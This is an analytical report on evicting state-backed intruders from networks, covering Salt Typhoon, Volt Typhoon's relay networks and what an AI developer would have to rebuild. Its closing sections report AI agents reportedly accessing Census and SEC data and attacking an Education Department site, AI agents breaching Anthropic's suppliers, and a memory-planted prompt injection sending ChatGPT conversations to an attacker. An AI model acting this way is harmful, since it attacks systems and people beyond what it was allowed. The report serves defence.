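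The rebuild order matters because systems depend on each other. Suppose staff cannot log in to the backup system until the directory works, but the only copy of the directory is in the backup system. A company that discovers this loop in a rehearsal can keep a separate login for the backups, but discovering it during a real rebuild may delay the work by days. ANSSI recommends deciding in advance how to test each step and when to stop and reverse a failed one. It also tells technical teams to let a system's users confirm that it works, because a payroll server can start correctly and still fail to process payments.

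Hardware is the other bottleneck. Defenders can erase and reuse old machines, but this destroys evidence and may leave an implant in the firmware, so ANSSI considers reuse risky for the trusted core. Buying thousands of machines at short notice requires money and a supplier with enough stock. Aramco could buy 50,000 drives because it was one of the world's richest companies, while Littleton needed outside help to rebuild a network that served two small towns. A company that keeps a few dozen spare servers and laptops can at least begin building a trusted core on the first day.

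Insurance may also not cover an attack by a state. Merck's insurers refused to pay for its NotPetya losses because its property policies excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action". In May 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that the exclusion did not apply, because its wording referred to military action and not to a cyberattack on a company outside any war. The parties settled in January 2024. Insurers have changed their wording since NotPetya, and from March 2023 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, required its specialised cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

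That exclusion is aimed at destructive attacks and would not obviously apply to a company that rebuilds its network because of spying. But such a company may struggle to persuade its insurer to pay for replacing machines that still work.

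## Judging whether the intruder has gone

After a clean-up or rebuild, someone has to decide whether it worked. Investigators can check only certain places for certain traces. If they find none, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they were to find a remaining foothold.

### What counts as evidence

The most direct evidence comes from comparing machines with known good copies of their software and settings. This usually works even if the intruder is inactive, because altered files stay altered. But a carrier that has checked 95% of its routers knows little about the other 5%, which may well be the oldest.

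The comparison also cannot reveal a stolen password. The Record reported that Anne Neuberger, then the White House's deputy national security adviser for cyber, said a single administrator's account at one US carrier could reach more than 100,000 routers. An intruder with that account's password could log in to any of those routers, even if they all matched their trusted copies.

A second search helps most when it uses different data, for example copies of the routers' memory if the first team read login records.

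Defenders can also set traps by attaching alarms to things no legitimate user has a reason to touch, such as an unused administrator's account or a file of fake passwords. One login attempt on that account is strong evidence of an intruder. If no alarm goes off, that is weaker evidence that the intruder has gone, because an intruder who already holds working passwords does not need to look for more.

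Warnings from outside don't depend on the victim's records. The FBI alerted Littleton, and US-CERT alerted OPM. Intelligence agencies can sometimes see an intruder's computers, and network operators can see traffic to control servers. Kapko reported that outside researchers uncovered Silent Train, Volt Typhoon's newer relay network. A specific warning is a good reason to reopen an investigation, but the lack of one proves little, because an agency may not know about the intrusion or may withhold a warning to protect its source.

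### How much a clean search is worth

Suppose there is a 40% chance that a foothold remains after a clean-up, and a search would find it 70% of the time. Out of 100 such networks, 40 would still have a foothold, and the search would find 28 of them and miss 12. It would also find nothing in the 60 clean networks. Of the 72 networks where the search finds nothing, 12 would still have an intruder, or about 17%.

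A second, independent search would find 70% of those 12 footholds, leaving 3.6 among 63.6 networks with two clean results. The chance that a foothold remains is now about 6%. In general, if r is the chance of a foothold before the search and s is the chance that the search would find it, the chance after a clean result is

r(1 − s) / (r(1 − s) + 1 − r).

This works only if the second search is independent, because if the logs hold no trace of the foothold, a second team searching them will also find nothing. The table assumes that each repeat search of the same logs finds only one in 20 of the footholds that earlier searches missed. Its last column covers an inactive intruder, whom each search has only a 10% chance of finding because it relies on spotting activity.

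| Clean searches | Active intruder, independent searches | Active intruder, same logs each time | Inactive intruder, independent searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 17% | 17% | 38% |
| 2 | 6% | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 2% | 15% | 33% |

Defenders don't usually know whether an intruder would be active or inactive. Suppose the 40% consists of a 20% chance of an active intruder and a 20% chance of an inactive one. Two independent searches for activity that find nothing would lower the total to 23%, nine-tenths of which is the chance of an inactive intruder. A third such search would lower the total only to 20%. If defenders instead compared software and settings with trusted copies, and this method finds 70% of footholds whether or not anyone is using them, a clean result would lower the total to about 8%.

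Confidence that an intruder has gone grows slowly with waiting. If an inactive intruder has a 5% chance of becoming active in any month, and defenders would then notice 70% of the time, a year without detected activity lowers a 40% chance that the intruder is still present only to 31%.

The estimated chance that the intruder is still present before a search matters as much as the search itself. If a search with a 70% chance of detecting the intruder finds nothing, someone who started at 10% would fall to about 3%, while someone who started at 80% would still be at about 55%. Two well-informed people can therefore read the same clean result and disagree about whether the intruder has gone.

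### The dispute over the US carriers

The public argument about Salt Typhoon began in December 2024. On 3 December, officials said the intruders were still inside US carriers and gave no date for their removal. According to Axios, an FBI official added that the companies that had worked with the government longest were "the furthest along". Jeff Greene of CISA said in Dark Reading's *CISA Issues Guidance to Telecom Sector on Salt Typhoon Threat* that the agency could not be certain of any eviction because "we still don't know the scope". The next day, Neuberger said she did not believe any carrier had fully removed the intruders, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024).

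On 27 December, Neuberger said she would feel "more confident" about eviction once the carriers had adopted minimum security practices. She also said that the intruders had erased logs and that many companies had not kept adequate ones. A day later, AT&T said it detected "no activity by nation-state actors in our networks at this time" (quoted in Fortune, 2024), but that it was still "monitoring and remediating" its networks.

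In a statement first made in late December 2024, Verizon (2025) said instead that it had "contained" the incident and had not detected the intruders "for some time". It added that an independent security company had confirmed the containment, but CRN's *Verizon Says It Has ‘Contained The Cyber Incident’* noted that Verizon did not name the company. Cybersecurity Dive reported that both carriers said they had evicted the group, although neither carrier said so in the statements it quoted.

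Lumen, which carries internet traffic for other businesses, did say it had ejected the intruders. A spokesman said an independent forensic analysis had confirmed this, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen reports that it has locked out the Salt Typhoon group*. T-Mobile gave more detail than the other three. Its security chief, Jeff Simon, told The Washington Times (2025) that the attackers had tried to get in through another carrier's routing equipment, and that T-Mobile had effectively removed the equipment connected to it, which an investigator with access could check.

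In the spring of 2025, an interviewer from Nextgov/FCW told Brett Leatherman of the FBI that the industry called its networks clear but people close to the investigation doubted it. Leatherman said the truth was "probably somewhere in the middle". The bureau had received no sign of full eradication from "some of the environments", he said, and carriers that believed they had contained the intruders were watching for them to reappear. He later told CyberScoop that the intruders were "largely contained", "dormant" and "locked into the location they're in".

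On 12 June, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Verizon for six sets of documents, including everything behind its conclusion that state hackers were no longer active in its network (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). She sent AT&T a similar letter. Both companies confirmed that Mandiant had written relevant assessments, but neither would hand them over, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert’s Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security* (2025). In July she asked Mandiant directly for the reports and for a list of any recommendations the carriers had not fully addressed. Mandiant did not provide them, apparently on the carriers' instructions.

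Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that by December 2025 government agencies had given him conflicting assessments of the Salt Typhoon intrusion. Some had seen no recent evidence of the intruders taking data, while others had reached the opposite view. A lack of such evidence would not prove that the intruders had left, because a dormant intruder would not take data either. In the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government* (2025), Warner said, "I believe they're still inside," and added that those who thought the intruders were out "have not shown us".

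On 3 February 2026, Cantwell asked the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, to call the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon to a hearing. Total Telecom reported that neither the carriers nor Mandiant had publicly answered her allegations. Later that month, Michael Machtinger of the FBI said the threat from Salt Typhoon and the rest of China's intelligence apparatus was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop. Federal officials were still warning about Salt Typhoon that September.

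### Claims about a network and claims about the group

Much of this dispute comes from people answering different questions. Most of the carriers' and officials' statements can be true together.

| Words | Who used them | Could a foothold remain if they are true? |
|---|---|---|
| "No activity" detected | AT&T | Yes, if the intruder is inactive or AT&T missed the traces |
| "Contained" | Verizon, Leatherman | Yes, because a contained intruder may still be inside |
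| Ejected | Lumen | No, unless the intruder has since returned |
| "Dormant" | Leatherman | Yes, because a dormant intruder is still inside |
| "Very much ongoing" | Machtinger | Possibly, but he was describing the group, not one network |

A group can remain a threat after one victim has evicted it. Cantwell's letter to Cruz, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*, cites the FBI's count of more than 200 targeted US organisations. It also cites reports that the group may have broken into email accounts used by congressional staff. Those reports, if true, show that the group is active, but not that it is inside AT&T.

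The same caution applies to a Homeland Security memo that Cantwell quoted to Mandiant. It said the group had "extensively compromised" one state's Army National Guard network in 2024. The intruders collected administrators' credentials and network diagrams that could help them attack the Guard's networks in other states. A carrier could be clean while the group uses what it learned there.

A House investigation in August 2026 found that three Chinese state-owned telecom firms still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*). Li Yan, of a state-run research institute in Beijing, replied that the report had not shown that those connections helped the attacks. ComplexDiscovery describes the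 evidence as concerning network proximity and routing. Removing equipment that a Chinese company openly owns would not evict an intruder hidden in the routers of an American company such as Verizon.

### What a credible statement would contain

A credible statement would let a reader estimate how likely the company was to find a foothold it had missed. For a large network, it would need to cover:

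- which networks the company searched, including those of businesses it has bought and its links to other carriers
- when the intruder broke in and how, and whether the logs go back that far
- how many devices matched trusted copies, and what the company did with those it could not check
- which passwords and keys it replaced
- who searched independently, with what data, and when the last search ended
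- which recommendations remain undone

A carrier might say, for example, that it had compared 38,000 of its 40,000 routers with trusted copies, isolated the other 2,000 and replaced every administrator's password. It might add that it did not know how the break-in began, because its logs went back only 14 months and the intruder was already present in the earliest entries. This would be less comforting than "contained" but much more useful, because readers would know that the original way in might still be open.

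Neuberger's test, whether carriers have adopted minimum security practices, only partly shows whether an intruder has gone. Better practices make it harder for an intruder to return and easier to notice one who moves around the network, but they do not remove an existing foothold. A carrier could adopt all of them without ever checking its old routers.

A company would also have to keep checking and update its statement, because an evicted intruder may return. Greene said in December 2024 that he did not expect the intruders to stay away once expelled, Fortune reported.

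### Who could check it

The company that investigated the intrusion knows the most about it, but its client controls what it can publish. AT&T and Verizon both hired Mandiant, an expert investigator, but the public has only the carriers' descriptions of its findings. Because both carriers used the same company, any blind spot in its methods could have affected both assessments.

The FBI and CISA can compare many victims and have intelligence that the carriers lack. But Leatherman said that the bureau does not see private networks as their owners do, and it was waiting for the carriers to report that they had removed the intruders. The FBI is therefore a poor independent check unless carriers give it direct access or detailed evidence.

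CISA may also hesitate to criticise the companies it relies on for cooperation. Gallagher reports that the agency commissioned a study in 2022 that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in US telecom networks, then withheld it for four years. Kevin Briggs, a former senior official who helped commission it, said his superiors feared that publishing it would damage relations with the industry. CISA argued in court that the study was privileged, and said it did not adopt the recommendations because the study lacked the evidence to verify its technical claims. Briggs's account is one side of an internal dispute, but an agency that relies on carriers' cooperation would find it awkward to contradict one publicly.

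A regulator could require evidence rather than rely on goodwill. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules that would have made carriers submit annual verification of their cybersecurity plans, though not proof that an intruder had left. It rescinded the rules that November, saying they rested partly on flawed legal analysis and would have been ineffective. Two weeks later Deb Jordan, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau, told senators that carriers needed a "verification regime", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack*.

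Warner and Cruz proposed a voluntary version in September 2026. Under their bill, government and industry would write best practices within 18 months of its passage, and independent assessors would certify companies that chose to take part (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). A certificate that a carrier follows good practices would not establish that Salt Typhoon had gone. The assessors could become a useful outside check if they also examined devices and logs for signs of an intruder, but a carrier with something to hide could decline to apply.

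### Why companies avoid saying more

Experts told CyberScoop that the carriers' statements were full of legalese. The only executive Verizon quoted was its chief legal officer. AT&T and Verizon have not publicly explained why they keep the assessments private.

If a carrier announces that an intruder has gone and someone finds an implant a month later, customers and shareholders can use the announcement against the carrier in court. The statement "We detect no activity at this time" would still have been true. The technical reports carry a similar risk because they may list every flaw the company failed to fix. In 2020 a US federal court ordered Capital One to give customers suing it Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach. A company's lawyers may reasonably fear that showing such a report to a Senate committee would make it harder to withhold in a lawsuit.

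The company also has a security reason to withhold details. The intruder will read anything it publishes, and a list of routers that nobody could check would show which footholds had probably survived. That justifies leaving details out of a public statement, but it is a weaker reason for refusing Congress, because Cantwell's letters offered to have classified material sent through the Senate's security office.

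Cantwell concluded that the carriers were "either unwilling or unable" to show that their networks were secure. Their refusal to release reports on their security is weak evidence that intruders remain, because a clean company would have nearly the same legal reasons to refuse. If 95% of carriers with a foothold and 90% of clean ones would withhold such reports, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of a remaining foothold only from 40% to 41%. The reports themselves could change that estimate far more, in either direction.

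## Stopping the intruder from getting back in

A victim can remove every foothold and still face the same intruder a year later. The intruder still wants access and keeps whatever they copied, which may include network diagrams, source code, old passwords and the names of the people who run the important systems.

Some of what an intruder has learned loses its value after a good clean-up. Old passwords stop working once they are replaced, and old network diagrams become misleading if the network is redesigned. But most of the staff and suppliers stay the same, and an organisation cannot rewrite all the software whose code the intruder has read. An intruder who already knows who manages the directory and which contractor looks after the firewalls can skip much of the research that Volt Typhoon normally does first.

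Even a small monthly chance of re-entry grows over time. Suppose an evicted intruder has a 3% chance of getting back in each month. Over two years, the chance of at least one return is about 52%. Halving the monthly chance lowers the two-year figure to about 30%. To do that, the victim has to leave fewer systems open to the internet, fix flaws faster and make the information the intruder stole less useful.

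### The KV-botnet takedown and what grew back

A returning intruder also needs to reach the victim without revealing where the traffic comes from. Volt Typhoon's first known relay network was the KV-botnet, made up of hijacked routers and firewalls in homes and small offices. On 6 December 2023 a judge signed the first warrant allowing the FBI to remove the malware from these devices. The Justice Department disclosed the operation on 31 January 2024.

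The operators noticed almost immediately. According to *KV-botnet*, by the internet carrier Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, they worked for eight hours on 8 December, about ten hours the next day and one hour on 11 December. They contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls then on the internet. They had started backup control servers around 5 December, a day before the first warrant.

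The malware existed only in each device's memory, so restarting the device removed it but left the flaw that had let the operators in. Even so, Black Lotus Labs put the reinfection rate at only about 21%. Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the original control servers in December and to the backups in January, and the main part of the botnet became inactive.

A second part, called JDY, survived. Its operators used it to scan the internet for possible targets. It shrank from about 1,500 devices to about 650 by mid-January 2024, but by June 2026 Black Lotus Labs counted more than 1,500. That is roughly JDY's earlier size, although Black Lotus Labs describes the change as more than doubling since the takedown. The disruption may have held JDY back for as long as two and a half years.

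The new JDY is harder to clear. It used to consist of two Cisco router models but now includes devices from at least seven manufacturers, so no single company's fix would remove most of it. The Hacker News (2026) also reports that researchers suspect its operators of offering it to several hacking groups.

JDY leaves an organisation that has evicted an intruder less time to fix a new flaw. Its scans of Fortinet equipment rose immediately after one such flaw was disclosed. Most of the addresses it scanned belonged to the US military and associated organisations.

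### Silent Train

Volt Typhoon had begun preparing a replacement for the KV-botnet before losing it. Black Lotus Labs' *Silent Train* (2026) dates the first consistent activity on the replacement to November 2023. The group used it more heavily after the takedown.

The operators hijack several devices and link them in a chain, so that the victim sees traffic coming from the last one. They carry out the intrusion through the chain, then erase their traces and abandon it. According to *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026), the group uses each chain for one entry into one target and builds another if it wants to attack the same target again.

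Michael Horka, the lead researcher, told Kapko that the group could build a new chain in under two minutes and that sessions averaged about four hours. The operators reserved particular types of device for particular positions in the chain.

Over three years, Lumen's researchers notified hundreds of victims, including telephone companies, defence contractors, universities with military ties, and water and energy operators. The most common locations were Hawaii, California and Texas. Sources told DiMolfetta that the campaign had also affected Energy Department facilities. Horka warned that the researchers had not seen everything, so their count may be incomplete.

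The group used Silent Train to exploit product flaws that the makers did not yet know about. Lumen counts four confirmed cases and a likely fifth. *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network* (Zorz, 2026) lists the confirmed products as Versa Director, N-able N-central, Cisco Catalyst SD-WAN and VeloCloud Orchestrator. The likely case involved Quest KACE.

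All five products belong to the control plane, and an intruder who works through one of them leaves less evidence than one who breaks into each machine separately. In several cases the intruders also erased or altered logs. Keeping the management system off the public internet could have prevented the first of these break-ins, but quick patching could not have, because no patch existed.

Some of what the group took would help it come back. Horka told Zetter that the intruders had copied credentials that could give them long-term access, as well as documents about network structure.

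Lumen sells security services, so it benefits when customers worry about groups like this. But the flaws in the four confirmed products are listed in public catalogues, and Cisco's researchers separately described attacks on one of those products, which they attributed to a group whose infrastructure overlaps considerably with Silent Train's. That group installed an implant that kept access to the Cisco controllers and stole encryption keys, so an intruder whose sessions are short may still have left something behind.

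### Why there is no single network to take down

The KV-botnet's devices stayed infected for a while, so the FBI could remove the malware from them, and Lumen could block the botnet's control servers. But investigators who identify a chain in Silent Train will probably find that the group has already abandoned it. Horka put the number of devices in use at any one moment at "effectively close to zero".

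Blocking one chain of devices barely slows the group. If it needs two minutes to build another for a four-hour session, it loses less than 1% of its working time. Lists of bad addresses don't help much either, because the group will use different ones against the next victim. Many of the devices also belong to ordinary people near the target, so their traffic looks local.

Disruption can still help. Lumen says it quietly disrupted parts of Silent Train while tracking the group, and its warnings led to investigations that uncovered the unknown flaws. The products' makers could then close entry points that the group had been using against many victims.

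For a single organisation, watching the systems Volt Typhoon wants to reach is more useful than watching the IP addresses it uses. The group can replace a relay in minutes, but it still has to reach the management system or the directory. A login to either from an unfamiliar machine deserves investigation, even if the IP address belongs to a nearby home. Black Lotus Labs similarly advises defenders to look for large transfers of data out of the network, even to nearby addresses.

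### The disruption of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department announced that it had disabled two Chinese hacking tools. QScan searched the internet for vulnerable devices and infected them, and QTRouter sent hackers' traffic through hijacked devices and commercial services. Both depended on internet domains that their makers had written into the software. According to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, the tools stopped working when the government seized those domains.

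This was not a takedown of Silent Train. *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and the US military's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF), attributes the tools to a group called QTFY and a company called Nanjing Xinjiuwei. It describes an indirect connection to Salt Typhoon through a unit of China's Ministry of State Security that did business with the company and had also dealt with one of the firms associated with Salt Typhoon.

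Lumen's researchers, who worked with the FBI on the case, attribute the system more cautiously. Black Lotus Labs' *Inside China-nexus cyber espionage infrastructure* (2026) describes a private "quartermaster", possibly from Nanjing, that supplies various Chinese hackers but does not itself carry out intrusions. The FBI's Brett Leatherman went further, telling The Record that the company sold stolen data as well as hacking services. The two accounts can be reconciled if the company both supplied other hackers and did some hacking itself.

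The aims also seem to differ from Volt Typhoon's. Damon Rouse of Black Lotus Labs told Cybersecurity Dive that the campaign looked like classic espionage, with no destructive components.

The agencies' list of attacks shows how long such a group can stay interested in a target. In May 2018 QTFY scanned the Department of Energy and failed to get in. In September 2024 it used previously unknown flaws against three of the department's laboratories. It also tried to get into a US election system in 2019 and an election system in June 2026, and failed both times. The Record reports that the tools breached several federal agencies, but the advisory lists the attempts on the Senate and the Department of Health and Human Services as failures.

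QTFY could also act quickly because it kept its old scan results. Uren (2026) notes in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* that QScan fed a database holding nearly a decade of internet scans. When a new flaw appeared, the group could look up who used the affected product. An organisation that had evicted an intruder years earlier might still be in that database.

| Relay system | Group linked to it | US action | What followed |
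|---|---|---|---|
| KV-botnet | Volt Typhoon | FBI removed malware, December 2023 | Main part went quiet; JDY regrew |
| Raptor Train | Flax Typhoon | Disrupted, September 2024 | Operators tried to prevent the takedown and failed |
| QTRouter | QTFY | Domains seized, August 2026 | Stopped working |
| Silent Train | Volt Typhoon | No public takedown | Group kept building new chains |

Raptor Train was much larger, with more than 200,000 devices according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet*. Uren argues that disrupting such systems is worthwhile but expects China to rebuild them because they are useful. Lumen's researchers add that several groups may share one supplier, so a single takedown can set back many campaigns. That applies to QTRouter but not to a system like Silent Train, which has no fixed domains for a court to seize.

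QTFY also subscribed to ordinary commercial proxy services and used them as relays. Lumen told The Hacker News (2026) that fixed lists of blocked addresses were therefore no longer enough. A group that loses its hijacked devices can still buy access to relays.

### Secrets in Microsoft's stolen email

The Russian group behind the SolarWinds campaign later used stolen information to extend an intrusion at Microsoft. In late November 2023, it guessed the password of an old Microsoft test account that had no second login step. It then took over a test application with high privileges in the corporate network and used it to read the email of employees, including senior leaders and security staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January 2024.

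That March, Microsoft said the group was using information from the stolen email to get, or try to get, into other systems, and had reached some of the company's source code and internal systems. Some of the emails contained secrets that customers had shared with Microsoft, which the group could try to use against those customers. The group also increased its password guessing, in some cases to ten times the January level. Microsoft had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems the company hosts for customers.

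Strictly speaking, any stolen secret that still worked was a foothold the defenders had missed rather than a means of re-entry. Someone had to search the stolen email for such secrets, as the intruders were doing, because Microsoft could not have found them by inspecting servers for implants. In April 2024 CISA ordered affected federal agencies to examine their stolen correspondence with Microsoft and reset any compromised credentials.

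Organisations can reduce this problem before an intrusion by keeping secrets out of email and making them expire. If staff email secrets at a steady rate and each one expires after 30 days, an intruder who copies the past year's email will get only about one working secret in 12. If secrets never expire, the intruder can use all of them until somebody notices.

### F5's source code

Stolen source code remains useful to an intruder long after the theft. In October 2025 F5, which makes BIG-IP, a widely used product that directs traffic to an organisation's applications, disclosed that a state-backed intruder had kept long-term access to some of its systems, including those it used to develop BIG-IP. The intruder had copied some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working on. The stolen files also described how a small percentage of customers had set up their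 equipment.

F5 had discovered the intrusion in August. It said it knew of no undisclosed critical flaws and no attacks using the flaws in the stolen files. Outside reviewers found no sign that the intruder had altered F5's software. F5 released fixes for 44 flaws when it announced the breach, and CISA gave federal agencies a week to update the main products.

Those updates closed the flaws F5 knew about, but the intruder could still study the code to find others, as CISA warned. F5's customers could face attacks based on the theft years later, even if F5 evicted the intruder completely. They cannot remove that risk by cleaning their own networks, and replacing every F5 device would be expensive and might only expose them to a similar risk with another manufacturer.

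Zorz reports that Volt Typhoon targeted F5 products through Silent Train, although the researchers could not always tell whether the group was using known or unknown flaws. Nobody has publicly connected those attacks to the stolen code. A customer can still prepare for an unknown flaw by keeping the device's management page off the internet and by limiting what the device can reach, which makes it harder for an intruder who gets in to move to other systems.

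### Connections and weaknesses that remain

An intruder may also return through a connection that was never part of the original intrusion. The Chinese state-owned carriers in the House investigation of August 2026 show how such connections can last. US regulators had already refused or revoked licences for Chinese carriers. Losing a licence stops a carrier from selling certain services, but it does not by itself switch off the carrier's routers or end its contracts with other networks.

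The evidence tying these connections to Salt Typhoon is weak, because internet traffic often crosses networks whose owners don't know what it contains. But a US carrier can review these connections without proof of a past attack. For each one, it can ask whether it still has a business reason to keep the connection and what someone at the other end could reach.

The telephone companies' weaknesses are a larger concern. If the disputed 2022 study that CISA withheld was right about US telecom networks, undoing Salt Typhoon's changes to settings would still leave many of the weaknesses the group could have used to get in. Withholding the study may have kept useful details from intruders, but it also gave the companies less reason to fix the problems and made it harder for outsiders to press for fixes.

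### How AI changes the odds of a return

AI systems can search software for flaws much faster than people can, which helps both defenders and intruders. Defenders benefit only after someone writes a fix and the device's owner installs it, while an intruder needs just one device without the fix.

A product's exposure to known flaws depends on how many flaws researchers disclose and how long each stays unpatched. Suppose researchers disclose six serious flaws a year in a company's firewall, at different times, and the company takes ten days to install each fix. The firewall is exposed for 60 days a year. If AI doubles the number of flaws found and the company works no faster, exposure rises to 120 days. To get back to 60, the company has to install each fix in five days.

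Finding more flaws can still make a product safer over several years, because each flaw the maker fixes leaves one fewer for an intruder to discover. This seems most likely for products whose makers write fixes quickly and whose owners install them automatically. Finding flaws does not help with equipment that no longer receives updates. Old routers and firewalls made up much of the KV-botnet, and the carriers still run old equipment that they cannot easily replace. A new flaw in one of those devices may stay open until the owner throws the device away.

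Organizations still often fail to install available fixes. In October 2026 Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed a contractor after a missed security patch led to a breach. Littleton's intruders had also got in through a missed patch three years earlier. In both cases the fix already existed, so discovering flaws faster would not have helped.

State hackers already use AI in intrusions. Anthropic, a US AI developer, reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations, including government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The company estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. Some of the passwords listed as obtained in Claude's output did not work, so the human operators still had to check its results.

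AI agents have also targeted US agencies without a foreign state being involved. In September 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that agents belonging to OpenAI, another US developer, had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. This suggests that a group could make many more attempts without hiring many more hackers, though none of it shows an evicted intruder using AI to return.

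Large-scale automation is not new, however. The FBI, NSA and CNMF found that QScan contained more than 200 ready-made exploits and handled over two million scanning and testing tasks in one day in 2024. AI may therefore make less difference to scanning, which was already fast, than to work that used to need a skilled person, such as studying stolen source code for a new flaw or reading thousands of emails for passwords and clues about who controls what.

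A victim can also use AI to search the stolen mailboxes and code for secrets and flaws, starting with whatever would most help the intruder return. It usually knows its own systems better than the intruder does, and if its logs are good, it knows what the intruder copied. But the intruder may have had the files for a year before the victim noticed, and the victim still has to replace every secret and fix every flaw it finds.

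## What a frontier AI developer would have to rebuild or check

A frontier AI developer has the same kinds of laptops, directories and cloud accounts that other victims had to clean. It also has large training datasets, model weights and training clusters, each made up of thousands of linked servers with accelerators (chips that do the calculations for AI). For each of these, the developer has to determine whether it can rebuild from a trustworthy source, check against a trusted copy, or do neither and simply trust what it has.

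| System | Best available remedy | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts and laptops | Rebuild | Phones and home computers that staff use for work |
| Office cloud services | Replace accounts and connections, check settings | The suppliers' own networks |
| Source code | Check against independent copies | Harmful changes that passed review |
| Build systems | Rebuild | Outside software that the build downloads |
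| Secrets held by software and AI agents | Replace | Secrets that nobody listed |
| Training clusters | Reinstall servers, check firmware | Firmware that the owner cannot inspect |
| Rented data centres | Mostly trust | The landlord's staff and management network |
| Training data | Check against earlier fingerprints | Poison already in the data when it arrived |
| Stored model weights | Check against an earlier fingerprint | Tampering during training |

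### Office software and the Cathedral test

The developer can give staff new laptops, accounts and physical security keys fairly quickly. Office cloud services take longer, because a company may use dozens of them and many have standing permission to read its data.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security start-up founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed how it had got into Anthropic while testing the company under a programme for outside security researchers. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that Cathedral's AI agents found ways in through third-party sales, HR and IT software, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

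Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or weights. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into the company's own software. Cathedral's claim that it broke in within 12 hours probably leaves out those attempts. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

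Cathedral says in its draft report that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and broke some of the programme's rules. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report for the Post. He thought Cathedral had found a significant problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better, but he said connected third-party applications are a risk for every company.

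Anthropic switched off the affected products until their suppliers confirmed the flaws were fixed. It found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. But a customer usually cannot inspect a supplier's computers, so it has to take the supplier's word that no intruder remains on them.

Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done in the company's systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right, it had to work out part of the intrusion from its own logs, even though it knew who the intruder was and had the intruder's written report. A victim of Volt Typhoon would have to work out the whole intrusion from its logs alone.

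### Source code and the systems that build it

Developers usually keep source code in a system that gives every version a fingerprint, calculated from the code and its history. If an intruder rewrites an old version, the later fingerprints no longer match those in an offline copy. Comparing fingerprints does not catch a harmful change that the intruder submitted through an employee's account, because that change is part of the official history.

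Someone therefore has to review the changes themselves. IFP, a US think tank, says leading AI developers' code can run to billions of lines. At 500 lines an hour, 1,000 people would need about a year to read one billion lines. A developer that knows when the break-in happened can limit the review to later changes.

AI systems can read code much faster than people can, but an intruder can write code designed to fool them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI developers, lists this among the threats. Using several models, including one the intruder could not have tested against, makes it harder to fool all of them with the same code.

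The build system is easier to deal with. The developer can set up new machines in two separate places, build the same code in both, compare the results and investigate any difference. Unless the SolarWinds intruders had compromised both sets of machines, this check would probably have exposed their method, which was to change the product during the build.

Ethical hackers have already reached a leading developer's code. On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron, using Anthropic's Claude, combined two flaws to take over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). They told CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) that it took them less than 72 hours. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity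 researchers breach OpenAI* (2026) reports that they also got into OpenAI's internal code repository before telling the company about the flaws. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) notes that this too was part of a bug-hunting programme.

### Secrets held by software and AI agents

A large developer's programs may use many thousands of keys and tokens to log in to each other. AI agents add more, because an agent that writes code or answers email needs access to the repository or the mailbox. After an intrusion, the developer has to cancel and reapprove each of these connections.

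Agents may also keep instructions in a memory or in files that they read before each task. In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made the Mac application send the user's later conversations to an attacker. OpenAI fixed that flaw. But a search for malware or stolen passwords would miss this kind of foothold, so defenders should also erase or review what each agent has stored.

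Third-party software has exposed AI companies' secrets too. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free tool that connects programs to AI models. The added code collected cloud credentials and other keys from machines that installed those versions, so the owners had to replace every secret the machines could read, not just those LiteLLM used.

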